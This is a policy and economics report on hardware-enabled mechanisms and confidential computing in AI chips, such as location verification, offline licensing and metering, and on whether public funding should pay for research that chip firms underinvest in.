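# Why Firms May Underinvest in On-Chip Security for AI, and the Case for Public Research Funding

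## What on-chip security features are and who would use them

On-chip security features are functions in a processor that protect the data it handles, verify the software it runs, or limit what its holder can do with it. They are common in consumer electronics such as the iPhone, where, for example, they block the installation of unauthorised apps. AI chips, the data-centre processors that train and run artificial intelligence models, have them too. Most AI chips are graphics processing units (GPUs), and the American firm Nvidia leads the market.

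Since October 2022 the United States has restricted exports of the most advanced AI chips to China. The rules are hard to enforce because neither exporters nor officials can reliably tell who holds a chip after its sale. *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024), from the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), describes one reported case. A smuggler set up a shell company in Malaysia, ordered 2,400 AI chips from a reseller, installed them in a local data centre to fool inspectors, and then shipped them to China. Moving a legally exported chip to a forbidden user or country is called diversion.

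Several policy researchers want security features built into AI chips. A chip could give evidence of the country it is in, or stop working when its licence runs out. Such a function is called a hardware-enabled mechanism (HEM). It is anchored in a chip, or in the equipment around it, and verifies or limits the chip's use. The same researchers often add that chip firms will not develop HEMs well enough or soon enough, and that governments should pay for some of the research. That argument conflates whether the research is missing with whether firms lack a reason to deploy what already exists.

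### How a chip comes to be trusted

The chain starts with a private key, which is a secret number. Nvidia fuses one into each of its Blackwell GPUs during manufacture, and no software, firmware or host machine can read it. A chip can use its private key to sign a message. The signature can't be forged without that key, and anyone with the matching public key can check it. The root of trust is the small part of the chip that holds such keys, and all the chip's other security checks depend on it.

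When a chip with secure boot powers on, it first runs a short program from read-only memory. That program loads the firmware, the low-level software that starts and controls the hardware, and runs it only if it carries a valid signature from the manufacturer. Old firmware with a known security flaw also carries a valid signature, so an attacker could load it instead of the current version. Petrie (2024), in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls*, describes the usual remedy, which is called rollback protection. The chip keeps a counter that can only go up, and rejects any firmware with a version number below it.

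Remote attestation lets a distant party, not just the chip itself, check the software that the chip loads. As the chip boots, it computes a short fingerprint of each piece of software and signs the fingerprints with a key that the manufacturer has certified. The distant party verifies the signature and compares the fingerprints with the ones it expects. It also supplies a fresh random number for the chip to include in its report, so that nobody can pass off an old report as a new one, as Gloria Z explains in *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* (2026).

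The trusted execution environment (TEE) is the part that customers pay for. It is an isolated area of a processor that keeps code and data hidden from the rest of the machine, including from the cloud company running it. Nvidia sells this as confidential computing. The CPU in the host machine also needs a TEE, and the two processors encrypt the traffic between them. According to *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026), the GPU releases the keys for a session only after the attestation reports pass verification. Without attestation, customers could not confirm that the isolation was on before they sent data. On the H100, from the Nvidia generation before Blackwell, the protected area covered a single GPU. On Blackwell it can cover eight, far fewer than the tens of thousands that a large training run uses.

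These security features fail if someone opens the chip and reads the key. Measures against this are called tamper resistance, and they vary in strength. In *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025) call a measure tamper-evident if it does not stop an attack but lets an inspector notice it quickly and cheaply. A tamper-resistant measure makes an attack too expensive for some attackers, and a tamper-proof one defeats every relevant attacker. Tamper-respondent designs react to a detected attack, for instance by deleting the keys when someone opens the enclosure.

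### The main mechanisms proposed

Four HEMs recur in the literature. Some are much closer to use than others, and much of the difference depends on whether they need only new firmware or changes to the chip itself. In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, Ansari (2026) rated 20 governance mechanisms on a version of the technology readiness level (TRL) scale, which runs from 1 for a basic principle to 9 for a technology proven in use. Ansari based the ratings on published accounts, not hardware tests, and took the more cautious view where sources disagreed.

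Location verification is the feature closest to being ready for use. Servers at known locations send the chip a challenge, the chip signs a reply, and the delay puts an upper limit on the chip's distance from each server. Existing chips can do this with new software. Ansari cites an estimate that such a system would cost less than $1 million to set up and maintain over several years, and rates the software version as near-term (TRL 4 to 6). A version with strong tamper resistance still needs research.

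Offline licensing would make a chip depend on a renewable permit. In Petrie's design, a regulator signs a small file that names one chip, gives the licence a serial number and grants a set number of clock cycles, the ticks that pace a processor's work. The chip checks that the signature is valid, that the file names the right device, and that the serial number is higher than any it has already used. It then records the serial number, counts down the cycles as it works, and halts at zero. Petrie's sample licence grants 10<sup>15</sup> cycles, which would last about eleven and a half days on a chip running at one billion cycles a second.

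Firmware could provide a basic version, even on chips already sold. Petrie roughly estimated that a proof of concept would take three months and a sturdier version six. Nvidia's public documents imply that the H100 has the necessary parts, but do not show how much secure memory is free to record used licences. The firmware version would be vulnerable to physical attack. Petrie's later design, *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025), addresses this by spreading thousands of small security blocks through new chips, with each block checking for authorisation separately. According to Ansari, 10,000 such blocks would take up less than 1% of a chip the size of an H100.

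Limiting fast links between chips is a narrower measure, directed at the training of leading models. That training takes many chips that exchange data at very high speed, so a chip with fast links to only a few others is not useful for it but remains useful for ordinary work. O'Gara and colleagues describe two versions. In one, the maker locks a fixed set of chips into a pod. In the other, chips authenticate one another before they exchange data, and a regulator or other trusted body can raise or lower a cap on how many may connect.

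The adjustable cap would probably need encryption circuits on the links, which the H100 had only on its connection to the CPU. O'Gara and colleagues suggested that later chips might include them for a commercial reason, to extend confidential computing across several GPUs, and Blackwell chips did. The circuits alone are not a cap, however, and Ansari still rates chip-level limits as speculative, the lowest tier. A cap may also be becoming less useful, because start-ups have already trained models of up to 10 billion parameters across continents over ordinary internet connections.

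Metering counts the work a chip does, in arithmetic operations, clock cycles or data moved, and signs the totals. A developer could use these totals to show that a training run stayed below a legal threshold. The H100 already has counters for most of these quantities, so reading them out requires only firmware. But engineers built the counters for debugging, and firmware interfaces expose them, so Ansari judges them the weakest of the metering designs against a determined attacker. Tamper-resistant metering needs new silicon, and Ansari puts it at TRL 2 to 3, meaning it is plausible but has no working prototype.

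### One component, two kinds of user

These features fall into two groups, depending on whom they serve. Protective features serve the chip's owner or user. For example, a TEE keeps a hospital's records hidden from the cloud company that processes them. Governance features let someone other than the owner verify or limit how the chip is used. Offline licensing is a clear example, because owners gain nothing directly from a chip that can switch itself off.

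Many of the underlying parts serve both commercial security and governance. With attestation, for example, the hospital's software requests a signed report before it sends any records, to confirm that the GPU is genuine and runs authentic firmware. An outside auditor could request the same kind of report from the same chip to confirm that an AI company runs its models behind the safety filters it has promised. Gloria Z points out that the two procedures are almost identical and sees this as a reason for optimism. Apple, Google and WhatsApp already market privacy features built on TEEs, so companies have a commercial reason to solve many of the problems that people working on governance would otherwise have to solve alone. CNAS similarly argues that research on protecting an AI developer's models from theft also makes HEMs more robust, because much of the threat is the same.

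The overlap is limited, as Gloria Z's post illustrates. An attestation report covers one isolated program, not whatever else the operator may be running on the same hardware. This matters to the auditor but not to the hospital, whose records are safe either way. Suppose a data centre has 10,000 GPUs, each performing 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second, and its operator hides 1% of the capacity. In about 100 days the hidden share performs 10<sup>24</sup> operations, enough to reach the strict threshold in a treaty proposed by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group that favours an international halt to the most dangerous AI development. Customer demand pays for the report on one program, but it may not pay for a full account of what the chip is doing.

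### Who the attacker is

How strong a security feature has to be depends on who is trying to defeat it. *Secure, Governable Chips* (CNAS, 2024), by Onni Aarne, Tim Fist and Caleb Withers, provides the standard classification, which has three settings. In a minimally adversarial setting, attackers spend little and badly want to avoid discovery, as might a large company with a reputation to lose. In a covertly adversarial setting, they will spend substantial sums but still want to stay hidden. In an openly adversarial setting, they will spend very heavily and do not mind being discovered, which might describe a government with a warehouse of smuggled chips.

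Commercial chip security is mostly designed to stop hackers and dishonest administrators at cloud companies, and locked cages and cameras deal with much of the physical risk. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025), a security study of Nvidia's confidential computing, places sophisticated physical attacks, such as opening the chip package to probe the wiring, outside the system's threat model. That is reasonable for a cloud customer, but a governance feature has to work against the data center's owner, who can take the chip to a laboratory and keep it there for months.

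The damage from a successful attack also varies by mechanism. If an owner extracts a chip's private key, a second device in a permitted country can answer location checks in its place. With link limits, a few compromised chips could connect clusters that are supposed to be separate. A successful attack on licensing does less damage, provided each chip needs its own delicate operation, because an attack that costs thousands of dollars per chip is an expensive way to unlock thousands of them. Petrie uses this argument to defend a firmware version that is admittedly open to physical attack.

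Better physical protection exists, but mostly for other products. O'Gara and colleagues note that much of the research concerns smart cards and small controllers that use little power. An AI chip draws hundreds of watts, so a sealed enclosure must release heat while still blocking probes. It also has to avoid false alarms, since even a low rate per chip would repeatedly interrupt a cluster of thousands of chips. Aarne, Fist and Withers suggest tamper evidence as an intermediate goal, which could be enough where inspectors can visit occasionally. They estimated that leading firms could achieve adequate hardware security with 18 months to four years of work.

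### What would show that firms do too little

This report tests the claim that chip firms do too little research on these features. There is already some evidence for it. CNAS called HEMs "underexplored" for high-performance AI hardware in December 2024, and O'Gara and colleagues list dozens of open questions, including how accurate location checks are near sensitive borders and how tamper sensors behave on hot chips. In April 2026, more than two years after the estimate by Aarne, Fist and Withers, Ansari still found that the mechanisms most useful for verifying a treaty were the least mature.

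Gaps in published research are weaker evidence of underinvestment than they appear. Chip firms publish little about their security work, so Nvidia may have already answered a question that is open in the literature. Even a real gap doesn't prove underinvestment, because some research isn't worth its cost to anyone. Stronger evidence would be cases where a gap is well known, closing it would be worth the money, and firms have still not funded the work. Cases where firms paid for the work themselves, as they did with encryption on the links between GPUs, would weaken the claim.

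Working prototypes that no firm adopts support the complaint that firms do too little. But they also suggest that firms lack a reason to deploy the technology, which a research grant does not provide. On the published evidence, software-based location checks look like a deployment problem, while tamper-resistant enclosures for AI chips look like a research problem.

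## The economic argument that firms will spend too little

Economists call it a market failure when firms acting in their own interest produce less or more of something than is best for society. The argument for public funding of on-chip security rests on five market failures. Four affect both protective and governance features, though not equally. Governance features have the added problem that many buyers would pay to avoid them.

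### Five reasons for firms to hold back

A security feature often benefits people who had no part in the sale. Economists call a benefit or cost to such outsiders an externality. *Why Information Security is Hard* (Anderson, 2001) gives an example from the economist Hal Varian. Computer owners might spend $100 on antivirus software to protect themselves, but would hardly spend $1 to stop attackers from using their machines to flood Amazon or Microsoft with traffic.

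A smuggled AI chip is a similar case. Its maker already has the money, and most of the harm falls on the country whose export rules the smuggler broke. Governance features therefore have a large externality. Protective features also have an externality, because thieves who copy an AI model from a data centre might use it to attack third parties. But most of the benefit of preventing the theft goes to the developer, who is a paying customer.

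Research also produces knowledge that other firms can use without paying for it, which economists call a spillover. The classic accounts are Richard Nelson's 1959 paper on basic research and Arrow's *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention* (1962). Arrow gave the example of elaborate tests showing that a metal resists high heat. A patent might make users of that metal pay, but it would hardly apply to another inventor who used the result as a hint to test related metals. Arrow expected firms to underinvest in research because they can't charge for all of its benefits, because it is risky, and because charging for knowledge limits its use even though sharing it costs almost nothing. The shortfall should be largest in basic research, which is useful mainly as a starting point for more research.

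Spillovers affect both protective and governance features. If one firm worked out how to keep tamper sensors reliable on a hot chip, its rivals could learn the method by buying the chip, taking it apart and hiring some of the engineers. The problem is smaller for Nvidia because a market leader uses more of its own discoveries than a small firm would, and because, as Arrow noted, a large company with many projects can insure itself against failed research.

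But market power also reduces the incentive to invent. Arrow compared a monopolist with an outside inventor who licenses an invention to a competitive industry. The inventor gains all the profit from the invention, while the monopolist gains only the difference between its new profit and its existing profit. Arrow's proof covers inventions that cut production costs, so it applies only loosely to security. Still, a firm that can already sell every chip it makes has little to gain from improving their security.

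Buyers who cannot judge security create a different problem. *The Market for "Lemons"* (Akerlof, 1970) illustrates it with used cars. Suppose quality is spread evenly between 0 and 2, each owner values a car at its quality, and buyers value it at one and a half times that. Every car should sell. But buyers can't see the quality, and at a price of p (up to 2) only owners of cars worth less than p to them will sell. The average car on offer then has quality p/2, which buyers value at only three-quarters of p, so nobody buys at any price.

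Anderson applied Akerlof's argument to security products. The buyer of an AI chip can measure its speed, but not how long a well-equipped laboratory would need to extract its private key. A firm that spends more on tamper resistance may therefore be unable to charge more for the chip. The blog post *Ruminations on the State of the Security Nation* (Financial Cryptography, 2010) objects that Akerlof's sellers know the quality of their goods, whereas sellers of security are often as ignorant as their customers. If so, good products still earn no premium, and nobody can know which products are good until someone tests them.

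This problem mainly concerns protective features. It is probably milder for AI chips than for most security products, because the largest buyers are cloud companies and AI developers with their own security teams. For governance features, the problem is instead that the regulator needs to know how strong the feature is, while the buyer may prefer a weak one.

Hardware and software makers can also wait for each other. A chip designer has little reason to give space to a feature that no software uses, and programmers have little reason to rewrite their software for a feature that few chips have. Anderson notes a similar problem with credit cards, which took almost two decades to become common because shops wanted customers who carried them and customers wanted shops that took them. Anderson adds that companies such as Microsoft succeeded by appealing to software developers, and strict security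 would have made their work harder. The British government cited market failure when it funded more secure processors through its Digital Security by Design programme.

This problem affects protective features because confidential computing needs support from the CPU and the cloud service as well as the GPU. It also affects governance features, since a chip that can sign location replies is of no use until someone runs the servers and someone else asks for the results. One large company can solve the problem if it makes both the chip and the main software for it, as Nvidia does.

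The remaining problem applies only to governance features. Owners are indifferent to the harm that an unprotected computer does to Amazon, but they dislike a chip that a regulator can switch off. They will pay more for the same chip without the switch if a rival sells one.

Firms may still have commercial reasons to build some of these features. O'Gara and colleagues suggest that location checks could give owners a cheap way to show that they still have their chips and are obeying export rules, and that other HEMs could help companies enforce their terms of service. Firms also sometimes build features that customers dislike if those features increase revenue elsewhere. Anderson reports that some printer makers added cryptographic checks to toner cartridges, and that a printer with a competitor's cartridge quietly dropped from 1,200 dots per inch to 300. The makers paid for this because it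 protected their cartridge sales.

### A small model of the research decision

A simple model shows why a firm that receives only part of the benefit of research spends less on it than would be best for society. The firm spends x on research, which succeeds with probability 1 − exp(−x/k). The constant k measures how hard the problem is, and spending k gives a 63% chance of success. Each additional dollar raises the probability by less than the one before. If the research succeeds, the firm gains b and society gains B, which includes b.

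The firm chooses x to maximize b·(1 − exp(−x/k)) − x. One more dollar is worth spending if it adds more than a dollar of expected gain, which is true while (b/k)·exp(−x/k) > 1. The firm therefore stops at x = k·ln(b/k). If b is below k, even the first dollar loses money and the firm spends nothing. The same calculation for society, with B in place of b, gives k·ln(B/k).

With invented figures of k = $20 million, b = $30 million and B = $300 million, the firm would spend $8.1 million, while the best amount for society would be $54.2 million. If the government pays a share s of the research cost, each dollar of research costs the firm only 1 − s dollars, so total research spending rises to x = k·ln(b/(k(1 − s))). This equals the best amount for society when s = 1 − b/B, which is 90% here.

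| | No subsidy | 90% subsidy |
|---|---|---|
| Total research | $8.1m | $54.2m |
| Paid by the firm | $8.1m | $5.4m |
| Paid by the government | $0 | $48.7m |
| Chance of success | 33% | 93% |
| Society's expected gain, minus research cost | $91.9m | $225.8m |

The firm's own spending falls by $2.7 million under the subsidy. Even a subsidy of exactly the right size replaces some private money, although in this example almost all of the public money pays for extra research.

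Externalities and spillovers make B larger than b. Poorly informed buyers and missing software lower b, since the firm can't earn much from a feature that customers can't judge or use. If b falls from $30 million to $15 million, which is less than k, the firm's spending drops from $8.1 million to zero. A hard problem with a modest commercial payoff may therefore get no private research.

### Why a finished design can stay unused

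So far the model assumes that a successful design goes into the chip. In practice, the firm decides whether to include it after the research is done. Suppose a design for offline licensing is finished and free to use. If the firm included it, it would gain $10 million in profit from customers who want to prove that they follow export rules, but lose $40 million in profit from customers who switch to a rival (these figures are also invented). The firm would leave the feature out because including it would reduce profit by $30 million.

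The firm's gain from the research, b, is then zero, and the formula gives a subsidy of 100%. The government could pay the whole $54.2 million for a 93% chance of a working design. But society would gain none of the $300 million, because the benefit comes only when chips include the feature.

Now suppose that the government also offers the firm an incentive worth $60 million, such as easier export licences for chips with the feature. Including the feature now leaves the firm $30 million better off, so the firm deploys it. The firm would also spend $8.1 million on the research, as in the first example. If the incentive were worth $330 million, b would equal B and the firm would fund all $54.2 million of the research itself. In this model, a research grant cannot get the firm to deploy the feature, but a reward for deployment also leads it to fund research.

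The government could create that reward in several ways. A mandate makes the feature a condition of sale, so customers can't switch to a domestic rival that leaves it out, although they might still switch to a foreign one. A procurement rule commits the government to buying only chips with the feature, which works best where the government is a large customer. An export incentive opens markets or speeds up licences for chips with the feature. It needs little public money, but it depends on export restrictions that firms want to escape.

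*The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026), which argues against restricting access to AI models, holds that adoption is the main obstacle to hardware governance, ahead of technical feasibility. It suggests that chip makers would accept governance modules in return for wider market access, and would prefer one multilateral standard to several sets of national rules.

That view fits location checks, which need only new software, much better than it fits tamper-resistant metering, which still needs research that Ansari expects to take years. Export incentives can't get firms to install these meters until someone works out how to build them.

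There is also a reason to fund research even when firms have a strong incentive to invest. If rivals can copy a successful design, each firm may wait for another to pay for it. If a mandate arrives before a good design exists, the regulator may have to either block sales or accept a weak version. O'Gara and colleagues argue that hardware takes so long to reach production that research must begin before a policy requires the technology.

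### What research returns to firms and to society

There is good evidence that research in general benefits society much more than it benefits the firms that pay for it. Lucking, Bloom and Van Reenen, in *Have R&D Spillovers Changed?*, followed American firms through 2015. They counted the knowledge firms gained from others with similar technology and subtracted the sales firms lost to innovating competitors. An extra dollar of research returned about four times as much to society as to the firm that spent it, up from three times in earlier data.

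In the model, this ratio is B/b, so a ratio of four would justify a subsidy of 75%. It would also make the gap smaller than in the worked example. With b still at $30 million, B would be $120 million, and society would want $35.8 million of research. But the ratio is an average over many industries, and nobody has measured it for chip security.

Jones and Summers (2022), in *A Calculation of the Social Returns to Innovation*, treated long-run growth in income per person as the result of all research spending and asked what rate of return would make the benefits equal the costs. Their answer for the United States was 67%. They also noted that firms can do too much research, for example when several duplicate the same work or when a new product mainly takes customers from an old one.

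Estimates for publicly funded research are higher still. Fieldhouse and Mertens (2023), in *The Returns to Government R&D*, identified changes in federal research budgets since the Second World War that neither the state of the economy nor other confounding factors seemed to have caused. Business productivity, meaning output beyond what extra labour and equipment explain, rose gradually after increases in nondefense research budgets, and the effect became clear after 8 to 15 years. The paper estimates the return on this research at 140 to 210%.

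Fieldhouse and Mertens found no clear effect of defense research on productivity. In a later paper, *The Social Returns to Public R&D* (2025), they combined several published estimates and got a rough return of just under 10%, or 24% by another method. They point out that secrecy slows the spread of military research and that 86% of the spending has gone to development, mostly of weapons. Chip security has a national security purpose, so these low figures could apply to it, especially if the government classified the results. Open research on chips that civilians buy should spread more easily.

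The US Congressional Budget Office published more cautious numbers in July 2026. *Estimating the Economic Effects of Federally Funded R&D*, by Campbell, Nelson and colleagues, models an extra $30 billion a year of federal research for ten years. Over 30 years, each dollar would add $3.57 to GDP if the government borrowed the money and $3.82 if it did not, according to Conversable Economist's *How Much Does Federal R&D Pay Off* (2026). In the model, most of the gains come years after the spending.

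Some of the benefit also goes abroad. De Souza, Fieldhouse and colleagues studied productivity in 69 foreign economies in *The Effects of U.S. Public R&D on Global Growth* (2026), and estimated that the United States captures only about half of the gains from its nondefense public research. For most research, this weakens the case for a single country to pay, but it could be an advantage for treaty verification because foreign inspectors would need to understand and trust the design.

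These studies measure output and productivity, not prevented harm, which would be the main benefit of a governance feature such as a location check. Their figures make it plausible that firms underinvest in research generally, but a government can't use them to estimate how large B is for a particular chip feature.

### Objections to paying for the research

B could be small, or even negative. Attackers who stole the key that signs offline licences might create permits for smuggled chips. A government could also withhold licences to put pressure on an ally or a domestic critic, and foreign buyers who feared this might choose chips from another country. Ansari lists such sovereignty concerns among the threats to hardware governance, along with more efficient algorithms and training spread over distant sites. If these harms reduced B to $25 million in the worked example, the best amount to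 spend on research would be $4.5 million, and the $8.1 million the firm would spend without a subsidy would be too much.

Supporters can reply that funding research doesn't commit anyone to using the result. O'Gara and colleagues value HEMs partly as an option for policymakers, and accept that nobody yet knows which uses will be desirable. This is a good reply for research on how features fail, because finding a fatal flaw is also useful. It is less convincing for research that produces a working off-switch. Once the design exists, requiring it becomes cheaper, and a later government may be less cautious than the one that paid for it.

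Public money may also raise engineers' pay more than it raises the amount of research. Goolsbee (1998), in *Does Government R&D Policy Mainly Benefit Scientists and Engineers?*, pointed out that most research spending goes on salaries and that the number of scientists grows slowly, so more government spending bids up wages, particularly in defense-related fields such as physics and aeronautical engineering. Goolsbee concluded that the usual estimates of how well research funding works may be 30 to 50% too high. Firms without federal money also lose out. Goolsbee's example, quoted in *Rerouting the Pork Barrel*, is computer manufacturers who must pay more for electrical engineers.

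Fieldhouse and Mertens found that private research spending rose after increases in public funding, so public money did not replace private money overall. But private spending rose only a little after increases in nondefense funding, and the larger rise after increases in defense funding later reversed. Their figures also cover the whole economy, so they may not hold for on-chip security. If few engineers know how to protect a high-power chip from physical attack, a new programme could hire them away from Nvidia or its rivals and add little research in its first years. Paying to train more engineers would take longer but would avoid some of this problem.

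Officials may choose the wrong projects. Wallsten warned in *The R&D Boondoggle* that programme managers may pay for research that firms would have done anyway, and that it would be hard to reward them for doing otherwise. This is an obvious risk with confidential computing, since customers already pay for it. Officials would also have to guess b and B. If they set the subsidy at 90% when B was really $120 million, the firm would do $54.2 million of research, $18.4 million too much.

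Government has other weaknesses besides poor guesses. Arrow cited the economist Charles Hitch's view that officials avoid risky inventions, although risk is one of the reasons for public funding. Fieldhouse and Mertens add that Congress often targets research budgets when it cuts spending, because the benefits of research are distant and hard to see. Such cuts would be a serious problem for a chip programme that needed steady funding for several years.

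The National Academies' *Funding a Revolution* (1999), a study of public support for computing research, took the objections to subsidies seriously but concluded that markets alone would still put too little into new knowledge. Its case for public funding was strongest for open, exploratory research that helps firms with their own work. In *Reflections on "The Simple Economics of Basic Scientific Research"* (2006), which looks back on the 1959 paper, Nelson thought it a mistake to see universities only as a remedy for market failure, since who does the research, and on what terms, affects how far the results spread. A grant to a university that publishes its attacks on tamper sensors could therefore be worth more than the same grant to a chip firm that keeps its results secret.

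Prizes would leave more of the choice to firms. In a comment published with Arrow's paper, Hitch described how the US Army Air Corps bought combat aircraft before the Second World War. Companies built prototypes with their own money, the Air Corps flew them against each other, and the winner got a production contract. Later the Air Force chose among drawings and paid the winner's costs, which gave companies a reason to promise too much. Competition also ended once the Air Force had chosen. A contest of the older kind would reward deployment as well as research. But the losers bear their own costs, so the method became impractical when a new aircraft cost $500 million or more to develop. A prototype enclosure for an AI chip should cost far less.

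Standards could help buyers compare chips and could get hardware and software makers to coordinate, at little public cost. But they work badly if the wrong party pays for the testing. Under the Common Criteria, an international scheme for certifying security products, the vendor pays the laboratory. Anderson found that this encouraged vendors to look for the most lenient laboratory, and he was dissatisfied with the outcome in each of half a dozen disputed cases. Standards are also of limited use where nobody yet knows how to meet them.

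Of the remedies in Anderson's examples, liability has the best record. When a customer disputed a cash withdrawal, American banks had to prove the customer wrong, whereas in Britain, Norway and the Netherlands the burden of proof was on the customer. The American banks spent less on security but suffered much less fraud, because they had a reason to spend the money well. A penalty for each diverted chip could similarly give the maker a reason to fund research and use the results. But officials could penalize only the diversions they detected, and at present they can't detect them reliably.

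## Confidential computing and shared roots of trust: the security that buyers have paid for

Chip firms have already put a good deal of security into AI chips because customers wanted it. The clearest example is Nvidia's confidential computing, its trusted execution environment for GPUs. *Confidential Compute on NVIDIA Hopper H100* (Nertney, 2023) describes the earlier features that led to it. The V100 checked that its startup firmware was genuine, the T4 encrypted the firmware, and the Ampere generation added a separate microcontroller that could reject withdrawn firmware versions. The H100 was the first GPU with full confidential computing, which customers could try from July 2023.

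Researchers had the basic idea earlier. In 2018, a team led by Microsoft researchers proposed Graviton, a design that changed the part of a GPU that processes commands. According to *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, the team could test it only in emulation because Nvidia's chips are proprietary. A workable idea was public five years before anyone could buy a product, and the chip maker had to be the one to build it. Microsoft, as a cloud company, was also a large potential buyer.

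### What the H100 encrypts

Companies have long encrypted stored files and network traffic, but a processor normally has to decrypt data before it can work on it. Whoever controls the machine can then read the data from memory. NVIDIA's *Confidential Computing for AI* calls this a critical exposure window, which confidential computing is meant to close.

With the H100, the customer's software runs in a protected virtual machine on the CPU, and the GPU cannot read that virtual machine's private memory. The CPU therefore encrypts the data and puts it in a shared area of memory called a bounce buffer. Anyone who controls the host machine can read the buffer, but the data there is encrypted. The GPU copies the data, decrypts it, processes it, and returns the results in the same way. Each message carries a tag that no longer matches if somebody alters the message. The two processors also keep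 matching counters, so they reject an old message that an attacker has recorded and sent again.

Data inside the GPU package is unencrypted. Nertney justifies this by arguing that common attack tools, such as a probe on the connection between two chips, can't reach the memory there. Leaving the data unencrypted also keeps the chip fast, because its compute circuits don't have to wait for decryption.

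The H100 also disables the debugging port, shows the data centre's remote-management system only the card's general health, and turns off the performance counters, which could reveal what the customer is doing. Turning off the counters creates a problem for governance, because the metering designs that Ansari reviewed depend on such counters. Hiding a chip's work from the cloud company may therefore also hide what a regulator wants to measure. A chip could keep the customer's work private and still support metering by releasing only signed totals, but the customer has no reason to pay for that.

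Nvidia runs the service that checks the chip's attestation report and confirms that Nvidia has not revoked the chip's certificate. Customers who keep their systems off the internet can run the check themselves, but they may miss a recent revocation. Either way, customers no longer have to trust the cloud company, but they must still trust Nvidia and the maker of the CPU.

The cloud company can still switch the protection off. This does little harm to customers, whose software will detect the failed attestation and withhold its keys. But it would be a serious gap for a regulator, because a chip's owner could switch the protection off and train any model it liked.

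### What it costs in speed

Most of the slowdown comes from moving data. On the H100, the CPU's encryption speed limits traffic between the CPU and GPU to about 4 gigabytes a second, according to Nertney, so filling the GPU's 80 gigabytes of memory takes at least 20 seconds. Once the data is loaded, the GPU calculates as fast as usual. The slowdown is therefore small for work that needs many calculations for each byte of input, but it can be large for work that constantly loads new data.

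Nvidia advertises that its newer chips deliver up to 98% of normal performance. Its *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down* reports tests of a 397-billion-parameter language model on Blackwell Ultra GPUs, using two prompt lengths and seven levels of simultaneous demand. Output fell by between 1.0% and 7.5%, and by 3.9% on average. Only two of the 14 combinations reached 98% of normal performance. Long prompts lost less than short ones, probably because the overhead of each secure handover to the GPU is a smaller share of a larger piece of work. The tests did not cover training.

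A customer who spends $100 million a year on GPUs would need to spend about $4 million more to get the same output at the average loss. The protection has to be worth roughly that much to the buyer, even if Nvidia charges nothing extra for it.

Some of the overhead comes from missing software. Tinfoil (2026), a company that sells private AI services, expects one source to disappear once the Linux kernel and other software support a faster form of encryption built into the hardware. This is a mild form of the coordination problem from the economic argument, because the slow version works in the meantime and customers who want the fast one are pressing for the software.

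### From one chip to a rack

The largest models have to be split across several GPUs, so protecting a single GPU was not enough for them. On the H100, data moving between GPUs also had to pass through bounce buffers, which slowed it down. Nvidia has expanded the protected area in stages.

| Generation | Largest protected group | Main change |
|---|---|---|
| Hopper (H100, H200) | One GPU, later eight | Encrypted traffic between CPU and GPU |
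| Blackwell (B200, B300) | Eight GPUs | Encrypted links between GPUs |
| Vera Rubin NVL72 | 72 GPUs and 36 CPUs | One protected area for a whole rack |

The eight-GPU mode for Hopper servers came in a later software release, as Nvidia announced. Blackwell's software also lagged behind its hardware. One version of Nvidia's *Trusted Computing Solutions Release Notes* lists general support for the B200 with only one GPU in each protected virtual machine.

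Nvidia announced the Vera Rubin NVL72 in January 2026, and VentureBeat described it as the first platform to extend confidential computing across all the CPUs, GPUs and the links between them in a rack. It is now in full production. A training run on 10,000 GPUs would need about 139 of these racks, and the traffic between racks needs separate protection. But the number of GPUs that confidential computing can protect together has grown from one to 72 in about three years, although no law required it.

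### Who wanted it

Some of the demand comes from companies that handle other people's data, such as Apple. Its Private Cloud Compute service runs AI features that are too demanding for a phone, and Apple promises users that nobody else can see their requests. Nvidia reports that Apple used Blackwell GPUs with confidential computing when it expanded the service from its own data centres to Google's cloud. Apple could hardly have kept its promise on another company's machines without similar protection.

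AI developers have a different reason, which is to prevent theft of their models. A trained model consists of billions of numbers called weights, and anyone who copies them gets the result of the training without paying for it. VentureBeat cites an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that the cost of training leading models has grown by a factor of 2.4 each year since 2016. At that rate, the training cost a thief avoids rises tenfold in under three years. CNAS noted in 2024 that leading developers wanted higher standards for both confidential computing and physical security.

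Nvidia responded in October 2026 by launching Confidential Bare Metal, which lets developers of leading models use dedicated servers in other companies' data centres while keeping their models and data protected, according to Sina's *英伟达扩展机密计算服务，新增裸金属部署选项保护AI模型与数据* (2026). The developer runs and verifies the machine, and Nvidia says the company providing it stays outside the trusted boundary.

Cloud companies now use confidential computing to attract customers. CoreWeave, which rents out GPUs, plans to offer the Rubin version, starting with selected bare-metal servers. CoreWeave executive Chen Goldberg said that security "cannot rest on a provider's promises about its own behavior." Attestation is a sensible answer to the lemons problem because it gives buyers a report they can check, but they cannot learn from that report how well the chip would withstand a laboratory attack.

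Developers also want to sell models that run in the customer's own building. Google offers its Gemini models this way on Blackwell hardware, and Nvidia presents confidential computing as a way to keep the customer's prompts private and stop the customer from copying the model. Dell and SpaceXAI have a similar arrangement. The developer needs protection from the company that owns the machine, and a governance feature must also withstand attacks by the owner. A bank with a contract to honour is less likely to take a GPU apart than a government is, but developers are now at least one group of paying customers with a reason to care about physical attacks by the owner.

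### Where the protection stops

Nvidia's published threat model does not go that far. Nertney lists the attacks the H100 should stop, including malicious software, firmware rollback, replayed messages and basic physical attacks such as probing a connector. Nvidia excludes the sophisticated physical attacks mentioned earlier. It also excludes denial-of-service attacks, since whoever runs a machine can always unplug it.

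An attack that is out of scope can still be difficult. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* points out that opening a modern GPU package is hard and likely to destroy the chip. But an attacker may not have to open it, because the GPU trusts the protected virtual machine on the CPU, and a successful attack there largely defeats the GPU's protection too. The buyer of an AI chip therefore depends on the security of two companies' processors.

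In 2025 and 2026, academic researchers published physical attacks that defeated the protection in leading server processors. Intel and AMD replied that such attacks were outside their threat models, and Nvidia said that physical controls reduced the risk to its GPUs. Physical controls such as a cloud company's guards and cameras are little help to a developer whose model runs in a customer's building.

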